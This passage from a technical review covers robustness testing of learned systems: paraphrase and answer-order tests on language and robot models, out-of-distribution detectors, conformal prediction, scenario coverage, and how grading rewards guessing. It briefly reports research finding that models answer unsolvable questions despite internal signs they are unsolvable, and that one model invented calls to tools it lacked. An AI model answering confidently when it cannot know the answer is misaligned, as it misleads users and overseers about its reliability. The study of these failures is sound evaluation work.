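Some researchers don't want language models to be deterministic in every use. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) says in its subtitle that deterministic inference "kills". Gond and colleagues recommend determinism for tasks such as auditing and testing, but not for creative work. Variation can also be a useful warning. If a model gives one diagnosis in 55% of runs and another in 45%, a doctor who asks several times will notice the disagreement. At temperature 0 on a deterministic server, the doctor would get the same diagnosis every time and might mistake that for confidence.

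A repeatable system can also be wrong every time, like the controller that never brakes. Qin and colleagues' definition of determinism compares only the outputs that appear, so a server that never answered would satisfy it. A repeated test covers only one exact input, so a deterministic model may still answer differently if the user rewords the question.

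## Experiments that change an input without changing its meaning

For most inputs to a learned component, nobody has written down the right output. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and metamorphic testing is a way around it. The tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, then compares the outputs for the two versions. If a network steers slightly left on one picture of a road and sharply right on a dimmer copy, the tester can tell that at least one steering command is wrong without knowing the correct one.

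Some tests require the output to change in a particular way. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) deals with vehicles that pool their laser scans. The test inserts an extra car into a recorded scene and requires

detections(scene with the extra car) = detections(original scene) ∪ {extra car}.

A detector that finds the extra car but loses a cyclist fails this test, even if nobody has labelled the cyclist.

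### The steps of a test

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 2,000 variants of 200 medical multiple-choice questions. They chose ten kinds of rewording, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, and instructed the model not to change any clinical fact.

Alkaeed and colleagues then checked that the variants kept their meaning. They used three models that predict whether one sentence implies another, rather than common similarity scores, which can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar. They kept a variant only if, according to at least two of the models, it and the original implied each other. This left 1,776 variants, of which 1,761 remained after further checks by two language models and a clinician.

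They then ran 16 small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on every version. They kept the answer options in the same order and always took the most probable option, so there was no random sampling.

On average, the models answered 7 to 17% of the reworded questions differently from the originals, depending on the model and the question set. But for 15 to 37% of the original questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

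The second count can make a bad model look good. The lowest figure, 15%, belongs to a model that answered only 29% of those questions correctly, when guessing among five options would give 20%. Its figure was low largely because it got many questions wrong in every wording.

A fair count also needs a baseline from repeated runs. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran one robot controller twice from the same 500 starting positions and got a different outcome in 4% of them. A 4% change in outcomes after rewording the robot's instructions would therefore not be evidence that wording mattered.

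### Shifts, video frames, weather and adversarial images

The first tests of vision networks made simple changes to the pixels. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) lists brightness, blur, rotation and translation (shifting the whole picture) among the usual changes.

Even a one-pixel shift can change a network's output, because many networks shrink an image by keeping only some of its values. For example, a layer that keeps every second value in the striped row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 keeps 0, 0, 0. If the image shifts by one pixel, the layer keeps 1, 1, 1. Real networks blend neighbouring values first, which reduces the effect but does not necessarily remove it.

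Video provides equivalent pairs without any editing. At 15 metres per second and 30 frames per second, a car moves half a metre between frames, so an object labelled a pedestrian in one frame should get the same label in the next. If the label keeps changing, the system will find it hard to predict where the pedestrian is going, as happened before the fatal Tempe crash in 2018.

Weather is harder to vary, because nobody can photograph the same traffic in both sunshine and rain. DeepTest, a tool from 2018, added effects such as fog and rain to camera images and compared the resulting steering angles. DeepRoad, from the same year, used an image-generating network to change the weather conditions. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes DeepRoad as an early example of metamorphic testing for driving. Metamorphic testing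 also works for whole systems in simulation. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that an earlier test of drones, which varied the geometry and the surroundings, uncovered collisions and perception failures.

Adversarial images, which researchers have studied for more than a decade, are the extreme case because someone searches for the tiny change that does the most damage. Suppose a model computes a linear score, the sum of wᵢxᵢ over the 150,528 colour values of a photograph, and every weight wᵢ is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by one brightness level (1/255) in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.015. Choosing each direction to raise the score moves it by 5.9, almost 400 times as far. A test with random noise can therefore miss a weakness that an attacker would find.

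### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements, so researchers can test changes to either input. Researchers commonly test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Each task has one instruction, worded identically in training and testing.

Li and colleagues reworded the instructions for OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters. On one group of ten tasks, with 250 attempts per wording, its success rate fell from 85.6% with the original instructions to 47.6% with a paraphrase. On a second group of tasks, rewording lowered the success rate by 36.8 percentage points for OpenVLA and 10.4 for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version.

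*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested seven kinds of change and found that a new camera position or a new starting position for the robot harmed performance most. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) summarises the camera results as a fall in success from over 90% to below 30%. In *ProGAL-VLA* (2026), OpenVLA succeeded in 1.2% of attempts after a moderate change of viewpoint, compared with 85.1% for the paper's own method.

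In *LIBERO-Plus*, changes to the language lowered performance by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven, and the paper calls this a minor impact. But a robot may also be unaffected by rewording because it ignores the instruction. Li and colleagues tested for this by giving the robots the instruction for a different task in the same scene. A robot that still completes the original task isn't using the instruction, so it is perfectly consistent under rewording, but it would also ignore an instruction to stop. Across three models and four groups of tasks, paraphrases lowered performance only where success depended heavily on the instruction.

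### Rewording questions about patients

When language models read medical images, their average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording the question changed overall accuracy by between −5.4 and +1.8 points, but it changed 5 to 22% of the answers about BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade findings in a mammogram, and 3 to 38% of those about breast density. The model that changed the most density answers became 1.3 points more accurate. Most of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

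*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that paraphrasing changed 8 to 23% of answers from four systems that read pathology slides, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. The paper calls this instability "disqualifying" in a clinic, where the same case must get the same diagnosis.

Results are better for some text tasks. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) asked models questions about patients' records in two wordings. Models with 30 and 70 billion parameters gave answers with the same meaning 97.7% and 97.3% of the time, while one with 7 billion did so 43.4% of the time. Finding a fact in a supplied record is probably easier than making a diagnosis, so these figures may not apply to diagnosis.

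*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports high consistency for both models on questions about H5N1 bird flu. The test ran each question 30 times in each of five versions, which called for different styles of reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced consistency only in GPT-5, and asking for intuitive reasoning did so only in Gemini. An engineer therefore can't assume that a wording that keeps one model consistent will do the same for another.

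### Answer order and prompt format

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question is an unusually clean test, because every word stays the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small model, which of four types of energy a radiator gives off. The model answered A in all four orders tested. A stood for heat, then electrical, then solar, then light, so the model gave four different answers that would have looked perfectly consistent to a tester who compared only the letters.

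*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) found that a medical model gave the same answer to only 23.4% of questions when the options were presented in five different orders. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on one set of medical questions fell from 76.5% to 32.0% when the options were shuffled. The model chose the same content before and after the shuffle only 28.5% of the time, little more than the 25% expected from random guessing. A mistake in matching letters to options would produce a similar pattern, so this second result needs an independent check.

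*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports that answer order tends to harm the performance of larger models less than that of smaller ones. Answer order could still mislead frontier models, and for Grok 4 on one small test it had a larger effect than random variation between runs.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam, using three prompt formats, and found that format had no significant effect on any model's accuracy. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with no additional prompt, 98.6% with an expert persona and 98.6% with a restricted answer format. Its error rates add up to 4.0%, so it must have answered at least 96.0% of the questions correctly in all three formats, which limits how inconsistent it could have been.

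Much of the measured sensitivity may come from the scoring. A program that looks for "Answer: B" may mark "The correct choice is B" as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that one model's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompts when scored this way, but varied by only 0.17 when another language model judged the answers. This is a good reason to distrust older results about prompt format. Scoring errors of this kind don't explain the changes that Alkaeed and colleagues found, because they read the probabilities of the options directly instead of interpreting free text.

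### Are newer models more consistent?

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions, using free-form answers and no deliberate randomness. They graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and mathematical answers as correct or incorrect. The table gives the percentage of questions whose grade changed with the wording.

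| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 39.8 | 33.8 | 29.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30.8 | 28.3 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31.7 | 16.4 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 11.8 | 7.7 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, inconsistency fell by about half on school mathematics and by nearly three-quarters on competition mathematics, but only by about a quarter to a third on the factual tests. Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones of the same family, and long step-by-step reasoning also reduced inconsistency, but neither eliminated it.

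GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) included models released up to mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It tested 15 models as agents on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five paraphrases of each task. The latest models were generally only modestly more robust to rewording than earlier ones. Most models performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, so they differed more in how well they handled rewording.

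Their measure is the accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by the accuracy on the original tasks, capped at 1. Because it compares averages, an agent that solves half of the tasks only in the original wording and the other half only after paraphrasing gets a perfect score.

### Five wordings at 95% accuracy

If a model answers 95% of cases correctly on each of five wordings, its average accuracy is 95%, but the share of cases it gets right on all five wordings can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. The share is 95% if the model fails on the same cases every time, and 75% if it fails on a completely different 5% of cases for each wording.

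A common alternative is pairwise agreement, the probability that the system's answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a case are both right or both wrong. Another is worst-variant accuracy, which counts a case as correct only if the system answers every wording correctly. The table compares them for 800 cases, with the failures spread evenly across the five wordings.

| Pattern of failures | Average accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Worst-variant accuracy |
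|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cases fail on all five wordings | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 100 cases fail on two wordings each | 95% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| 150 cases fail on one wording, 10 on all five | 95% | 92.5% | 80% |
| 200 cases fail on one wording each | 95% | 90% | 75% |

The two middle rows have the same average accuracy and pairwise agreement, but the number of cases with at least one failure rises from 100 to 160. A model that is always wrong also gets a perfect pairwise agreement score. Worst-variant accuracy is the better measure for a safety-critical system, because a patient may use the one wording that fails.

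Worst-variant accuracy has its own weakness: it depends on the number of wordings tested. If failures are independent, 95% accuracy on each wording gives a worst-variant accuracy of 77% with five wordings but only 36% with 20. A report of worst-variant accuracy is therefore meaningless unless it states how many variants the tester tried and how they were chosen. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases that cause errors. This finds more failures than ordinary rewording would, but it is a poorer guide to how often users will encounter them.

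Worst-variant accuracy also mixes consistency with ability. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested nine models on whether mathematical statements were true, using about six paraphrases of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 86% accuracy and was right on every version of 50% of the theorems. DeepSeek V3 had 96.4% accuracy and was right on every version of 82%. Most of the gap between 50% and 82% follows from the difference in accuracy alone, since six independent answers would all be right 40% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 80% for DeepSeek V3.

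Thomas and Thomas therefore looked only at the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. At least one paraphrase changed Claude Haiku's answer on 18 of these (41.9%) and DeepSeek's on two (4.7%). This is better evidence of a difference in consistency, though the sample is small. The test also contains only true statements, so a program that always answered "true" would get a perfect score.

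### Voting and training

The simplest remedy is to run several variants of the input and take the most common result. Faghih and colleagues' results suggest that this does little to improve accuracy. On school mathematics, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and 93.6% with the most common result across all wordings.

Voting can also fail on a biased model. Phi-3-mini's four answers about the radiator were heat, electrical, solar and light, so the vote is tied. Averaging the probabilities works better in this case because heat has the highest average. It received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in the three orders where the model chose another answer, and the highest probability of any option in the fourth.

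Li and colleagues explain the limits of averaging with a formula. Let bₖ be the systematic error that wording k causes in a robot's movement, and let v be the variance of the random error, assumed equal for all K wordings. The expected squared error of the average movement is

(average of the bₖ)² + v/K.

Averaging over wordings reduces the variance, v, but it reduces the systematic error only if the errors from different wordings cancel. If three wordings each cause the same systematic error of 0.3, and v = 0.03, averaging lowers the expected squared error only from 0.12 to 0.10.

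One experiment ran OpenVLA on three paraphrases of an instruction and used whichever of the three resulting movements was closest to the other two. The success rate was 53.2%, compared with 47.6% for one paraphrase and 85.6% for the original instruction. The gain over one paraphrase was too small to distinguish from chance.

Training on paraphrases worked far better. After about an hour of additional training with varied instructions, paraphrasing no longer reduced OpenVLA's success. A control model with the same amount of additional training on the original instructions still lost 32 points. The improvement carried over to phrasings that Li and colleagues had excluded from training, and the robot depended on its instructions as much as before.

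Another approach rewards the model directly for giving equal outputs on equivalent inputs. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared this with ordinary training on several camera views. When a real robot had to put headphones on a stand with the camera in a new position, success rose from 5 of 30 attempts to 14. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score a robot's performance and found that training them to give similar scores when an instruction is paraphrased also made the scores more accurate. Averaging scores over paraphrases helped only partly and required several runs for each score.

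Rewarding consistency alone is risky because a model can earn the full reward by giving every question the same answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses no accuracy reward for open-ended questions, but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The paper measures the similarity of answers by the word sequences they share, so two answers that differ only in the word "not" would still score highly.

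A third remedy is to have a language model paraphrase the question before answering it. Faghih and colleagues report that this increased correct answers about obscure facts for six of the seven models they tried. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it abstained much less often. This would be a bad trade for a system that has a safe fallback when the model abstains.

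### When equivalent inputs are not equivalent

A sceptic can object, with good evidence, that many of these failures are correct responses to inputs whose meaning has changed. In Li and colleagues' study, one author reviewed 240 paraphrases that a language model had approved and judged that 78 of them, or 32%, changed the robot's task. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 paraphrases from one category and found that 7 of them, or 47%, were wrong. In mathematics, changing even one symbol can change the meaning. For example, √x ≥ 0 is true for every x ≥ 0, but √x > 0 is false when x = 0.

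Bad paraphrases can also change how models rank. Thomas and Thomas found four bad paraphrases among 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, an existing mathematics test, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. Their method flags a paraphrase when most models get the original right and the paraphrase wrong. This takes little work, but a weakness shared by all the models would produce the same pattern, so a person still has to check the flagged paraphrases.

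The best way to check whether bad paraphrases explain these results is to remove the doubtful pairs and recount. When Li and colleagues kept only the paraphrases judged equivalent, every estimated loss stayed within its original margin of error. In Alkaeed and colleagues' study, a clinician confirmed that 98 to 99% of the variants that had passed the automatic checks kept their meaning, and the models still changed their answers. Bad paraphrases therefore inflate some results but cannot explain all of them.

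People also disagree about what the specification should treat as equivalent. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compared 6,614 pairs of patient questions, one framed positively and the other negatively, and gave the models the same clinical evidence for both. The framing influenced the answers. A worried patient may reasonably get a gentler reply than a hopeful one, but only the assessment of the treatment has to match, because the evidence is the same.

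Fog is a similar case for cars. A driver should slow down in fog, so a test that requires the same speed as in sunshine would penalise safe behaviour. The tester can instead require that adding fog never makes the car go faster, and that a visible pedestrian gets the same label in the pictures with and without fog. If the fog is thick enough to hide the pedestrian, the two pictures are no longer equivalent for the labelling test, and somebody has to specify what the car should do when visibility is that poor.

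## Experiments with inputs outside the training data

A rule for thick fog helps only if the car can detect when fog is too thick for its camera. Adequate completeness likewise requires detecting every unforeseen input for which a learned component has no good answer, so that the system can abstain. Researchers usually test this with out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in the training data. They train a network on one collection of pictures, give it pictures from another, and count how often a detector identifies the difference.

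### How a detector scores an input

A detector computes a number s(x) for each input x, which should be high if the input is familiar. It accepts x if s(x) is at least a threshold τ, and raises an alarm otherwise. Engineers usually set τ so that 95% of familiar test inputs pass, a choice that requires no unfamiliar examples. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, so they compare detectors by their miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass.

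The simplest score for detecting inputs outside the training data is the highest softmax probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so it discards their overall level. Class scores of 10, 5 and 5 give a highest probability of 98.7%, and so do scores of 5, 0 and 0. A detector that uses the highest class score would distinguish the two inputs.

Other detectors look at the network's features, the numbers it computes before the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features φ lie from the average μ for a class, relative to their usual spread Σ:

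d = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ).

If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and an input is 3 away from the average in both, the distance is 9/1 + 9/100 = 9.09. Nearly all of it comes from the feature that varies less. The detector takes the distance to the nearest class and reverses its sign, so familiar inputs score higher.

### Near misses and easy cases

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 23 detectors, including its own, which combines features from early and late layers. The table gives miss rates in percent, at a 5% false-alarm rate, for a common image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

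| Unfamiliar pictures | Group | Highest softmax probability | Krumpl and colleagues' detector | Lowest of all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | near | 85.5 | 82.7 | 69.5 |
| NINCO | near | 76.2 | 70.3 | 58.9 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 67.1 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| iNaturalist | far | 59.7 | 36.3 | 26.3 |
| Textures | far | 70.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Handwritten digits | extreme | 78.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The near sets contain objects that resemble ImageNet's classes without belonging to them. They are the most relevant for driving, since a car is far more likely to encounter an unfamiliar kind of vehicle than a handwritten digit. Even the best detector missed more than half of the pictures in both near sets.

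Some of these misses are excusable. One SSB-Hard picture labelled "black olives" shows a pizza, and the detector matched it to ImageNet's pizza class. It also matched a "cruise liner" to the ocean liner class. NINCO's pictures were chosen more carefully to avoid such overlaps, yet the lowest miss rate on it was still 59%. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model that matches pictures with text, reports a similar gap, with 61% missed on NINCO and 18% on Textures.

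Inputs that differ more from the training data are not always easier to detect either. One common score, the "energy", is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the class scores. In Krumpl and colleagues' test, detection with this score missed every handwritten digit, and the average miss rate was 97%. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average of 50% for the same score on ImageNet. The two averages cover different sets of pictures, but a difference in how the networks were trained probably explains most of the gap.

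### Rankings that do not transfer

The detector that does best on a standard benchmark may not be the best choice for other images. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on 17 collections of familiar images. The ranking changed repeatedly from one collection to another, and it also changed when the underlying vision model was replaced. Every detector missed at least 89% of the unfamiliar images on its worst collection.

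They explain the reversals by distinguishing two kinds of evidence. "Level" is how strongly an image matches its best class, and "sharpness" is how far that class stands out from the others. On a collection of bird photographs, a detector based on level missed 2% of the unfamiliar images and one based on sharpness missed 23%. On ImageNet, the level detector missed 73% and the sharpness detector missed 60%.

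As a remedy, De la Jara and colleagues convert the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among familiar images and use the lowest of the three, so a single suspicious value is enough to raise an alarm. This reduced the sharpness detector's average miss rate on five tasks from 42.6% to 30.5%, while adding random noise as an extra score raised it to 54.1%. The combined detector still had a miss rate of 54% on ImageNet. They recommend retesting a detector whenever the images or the vision model change.

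Tuning a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs can make it depend on those examples. Krumpl and colleagues tested one such detector by measuring how often it scored a random familiar image higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50%. The detector reached 98.4% on average across three medical tasks but only 54.4% on ImageNet.

### What familiar examples cannot teach

Suppose a detector is trained on road photographs to flag inputs from outside a car's surroundings, and none of the photographs shows a flooded road. Flooded roads may be a rare part of those surroundings that the sample missed, or they may not occur there at all. The training data are the same in both cases, so the detector classifies a flooded road the same way in both and is wrong in one of them.

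In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about this difficulty. They call detection learnable if some method's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Detection is not learnable if those pairs are unrestricted, partly because the two distributions can overlap, so the same image may come from either one.

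Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this case if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition because it can produce only finitely many images. In principle, a detector could memorise every familiar image, but this would be impractical.

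Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the amount of data needed may vary from one distribution to another, because an unfamiliar input could be arbitrarily close to a familiar one. If every unfamiliar input is known to be more than a distance g from every familiar one, a detector can accept exactly the inputs within g of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

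The training set may have to be enormous, however. Suppose familiar inputs can lie anywhere in a box 10g wide in every direction, with distance defined as the largest difference in any single value. One example in every cell of width g is then enough. That means 100,000 examples for a controller with five inputs, but 10³⁰⁷² for a small photograph with 3,072 colour values. Practical detectors can work with far fewer examples because real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the box and the detectors measure distance between features instead of pixels.

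The theory fits the benchmark results fairly well. Inputs very different from the training data leave a wider gap than inputs that closely resemble it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

### One real alarm in 500

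Even a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar frames, far better than the near-miss results, produces mostly false alarms if such frames are rare. Let π be the share of frames that are unfamiliar, c the share of these that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames (c) and 5% of familiar ones (f). Then 10,000 frames produce on average 0.95 real alarms and 500 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 500 is real. At ten frames a second, the detector raises a false alarm every two seconds on average, while an unfamiliar frame arrives about once in 17 minutes. A car that braked at every alarm would be undrivable and probably dangerous to the traffic behind it.

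Catching more unfamiliar frames would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all of them (c = 100%), only 1 alarm in 500 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. Raising the alarm threshold enough to achieve that would also make the detector miss more unfamiliar frames.

The designer could require three alarms in a row, but this would reduce false alarms to about one every 13 minutes only if they were independent. Successive frames are nearly identical, so an odd shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two as well. Unfamiliar frames also come in runs. A rate of 1 in 10,000 frames could mean that one strange object appears every 28 hours and stays in view for ten seconds, so engineers should count encounters as well as frames.

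### Answering only the easier cases

A component can get an unfamiliar input right and a familiar one wrong. Selective prediction therefore aims to filter out likely errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. The system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, and engineers report its coverage, which is the share of inputs it answered, and its accuracy on those inputs.

Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 photographs and makes 60 mistakes:

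| Lowest confidence accepted | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy on answered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 60 | 100% | 94.0% |
| 70% | 950 | 35 | 95% | 96.3% |
| 90% | 850 | 15 | 85% | 98.2% |
| 99% | 600 | 3 | 60% | 99.5% |

The first 50 abstentions remove 25 errors, but the last 250 remove only 12, because most of those answers were right. Three errors remain even at the strictest threshold because the classifier was confident in those wrong answers. Reporting only the 99.5% accuracy would hide that the system had declined 40% of the photographs.

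The table depends only on how the classifier ranks its answers by confidence. If the classifier halved every confidence value, an engineer could halve the threshold and get the same table. The table's figures also apply only to photographs like those in the test. On unfamiliar inputs the classifier may be confident and wrong, as the high miss rates for softmax probability suggest. The accuracy of its accepted answers can then fall without coverage falling.

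### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. It works with any classifier:

1. Set aside n labelled photographs that the classifier has not been trained on.
2. For each, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff q.
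4. For a new photograph, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 photographs, the cutoff is the 95th score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A photograph with probabilities of 0.70 for pedestrian, 0.25 for cyclist and 0.05 for signpost gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, so a car could drive in a way that is safe for both.

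If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the cutoff, in which case the set contains the right label. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the sets will then be large.

The guarantee on coverage, which is how often the set contains the right label, holds on average over all photographs. If 10% of them show night scenes, coverage could be 99% by day and 59% by night and still average 95%. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with a single label, which look like definite answers. If half of the sets have one label and all the failures fall in that half, 10% of the single-label sets are wrong.

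The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the old and new photographs would not change the probability of the data. If the engineer collected the 99 photographs in summer and the car now drives in snow, the new scores may be systematically higher. If 30% of them exceed the cutoff, the sets contain the right label only 70% of the time, and the procedure does not reveal this without new labels. Successive video frames also violate the assumption, because 99 frames from one street provide little information about the next street.

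Some statistical corrections for changing conditions require knowing how much more common each kind of input has become, and others adjust the cutoff once the correct answers are known. A self-driving car rarely gets either kind of information in time to handle something it has never encountered.

The same ranking can also calibrate an out-of-distribution detector. If the detector raises an alarm whenever an input scores lower than almost all of the calibration images, its false-alarm rate has a guaranteed limit under the same assumption, but it is not guaranteed to detect any out-of-distribution inputs. De la Jara and colleagues use closely related percentiles but do not claim a guaranteed limit, partly because their three scores share the same calibration data.

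### Language models that should decline

A question put to a language model can look ordinary and still have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training targets.

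That average comes from only two pairs of models, according to Ravikumar, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable, but that the models often answer unsolvable problems anyway. If so, this failure is at least partly due to what training rewards.

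### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucination on the way most tests are graded. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing can never lower the score. Ravikumar points out that on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and declining to answer earns nothing.

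A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a wrong answer costs λ points and the model's answer has probability p of being right. The expected score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make a model answer only when it is more than 90% sure, the grader therefore sets λ to 0.9/0.1, or 9. With λ = 1, answering pays above 50%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in the instructions, so that the model can adapt to it.

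The penalty for wrong answers can change which method scores higher. In Faghih and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 gave slightly more right answers but many more wrong ones when it paraphrased questions before answering them. Paraphrasing raises the score under ordinary grading, but with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the score per 100 questions falls from −30.3 to −55.9.

Ravikumar cites a 2025 index by Jackson and colleagues that uses this penalty. Only three of its 36 models scored above zero, so a program that answered no questions would have scored at least as well as the other 33. This is also a reason to report abstention rates alongside scores, as Ravikumar recommends. He wants graders to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and to exclude safety refusals, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to.

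The incentive may also affect training. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2026) in which a model rewarded for correct answers to school mathematics became more likely to call software tools it did not have, although the mathematics involved no tools. Further training reduced the problem only by making the model less useful.

Both AbstentionBench and the index date from 2025, so their figures may understate how well the leading models of 2026 perform. Ravikumar, writing in September 2026, accepts that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models but doubts that it will close while the main benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. A model that abstains well on obscure facts may still fail to abstain on an ambiguous dosage question, so developers need to measure abstention on the kinds of questions their system will receive.

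### Listing the conditions in advance

Engineers can also try to make unfamiliar inputs rarer by planning what the training and test data must contain. A scenario catalogue lists typical situations, such as a car cutting in from the next lane, with a range for each quantity. If the car's own speed can take 16 values, the other car's speed 16 and the gap between them 46, this entry describes 11,776 cases. A simulator can run them all, but adding weather, road surface and lighting soon produces too many cases to run.

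Combinatorial coverage keeps the number manageable by requiring only pairs of conditions, as in Cheng and colleagues' count. Nine well-chosen images can cover all 21 pairs in their example of weather, road surface and road shape. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions with three values each give about 3.5 billion scenarios but only 1,710 pairs. In general, n conditions with at most α values each have at most

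½n(n − 1)α²

pairs, so the number of images needed grows no faster than this.

Data that cover every pair of conditions can still miss a dangerous combination of three. In the small example, the nine images leave out half of the 18 scenarios, perhaps including a curve on tarmac in the rain, even though the data contain curves in the rain, curves on tarmac and rain on tarmac. Requiring all triples of the 20 conditions would raise the number of combinations to cover from 1,710 to 30,780. Somebody also has to label every image with its conditions.

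Cheng and colleagues apply the same idea to neurons inside the network, so they don't need a list of road conditions. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, but pairs of neurons have only 130,560 possible combinations of these states. An engineer can count how many of these combinations the test data produce, but would find it much harder to say what a missing one would look like on the road.

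### Estimating what remains unseen

No catalogue contains a situation that nobody thought of, but the data can indicate how common such situations are. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a simple estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new type:

number of types seen exactly once / total number of observations.

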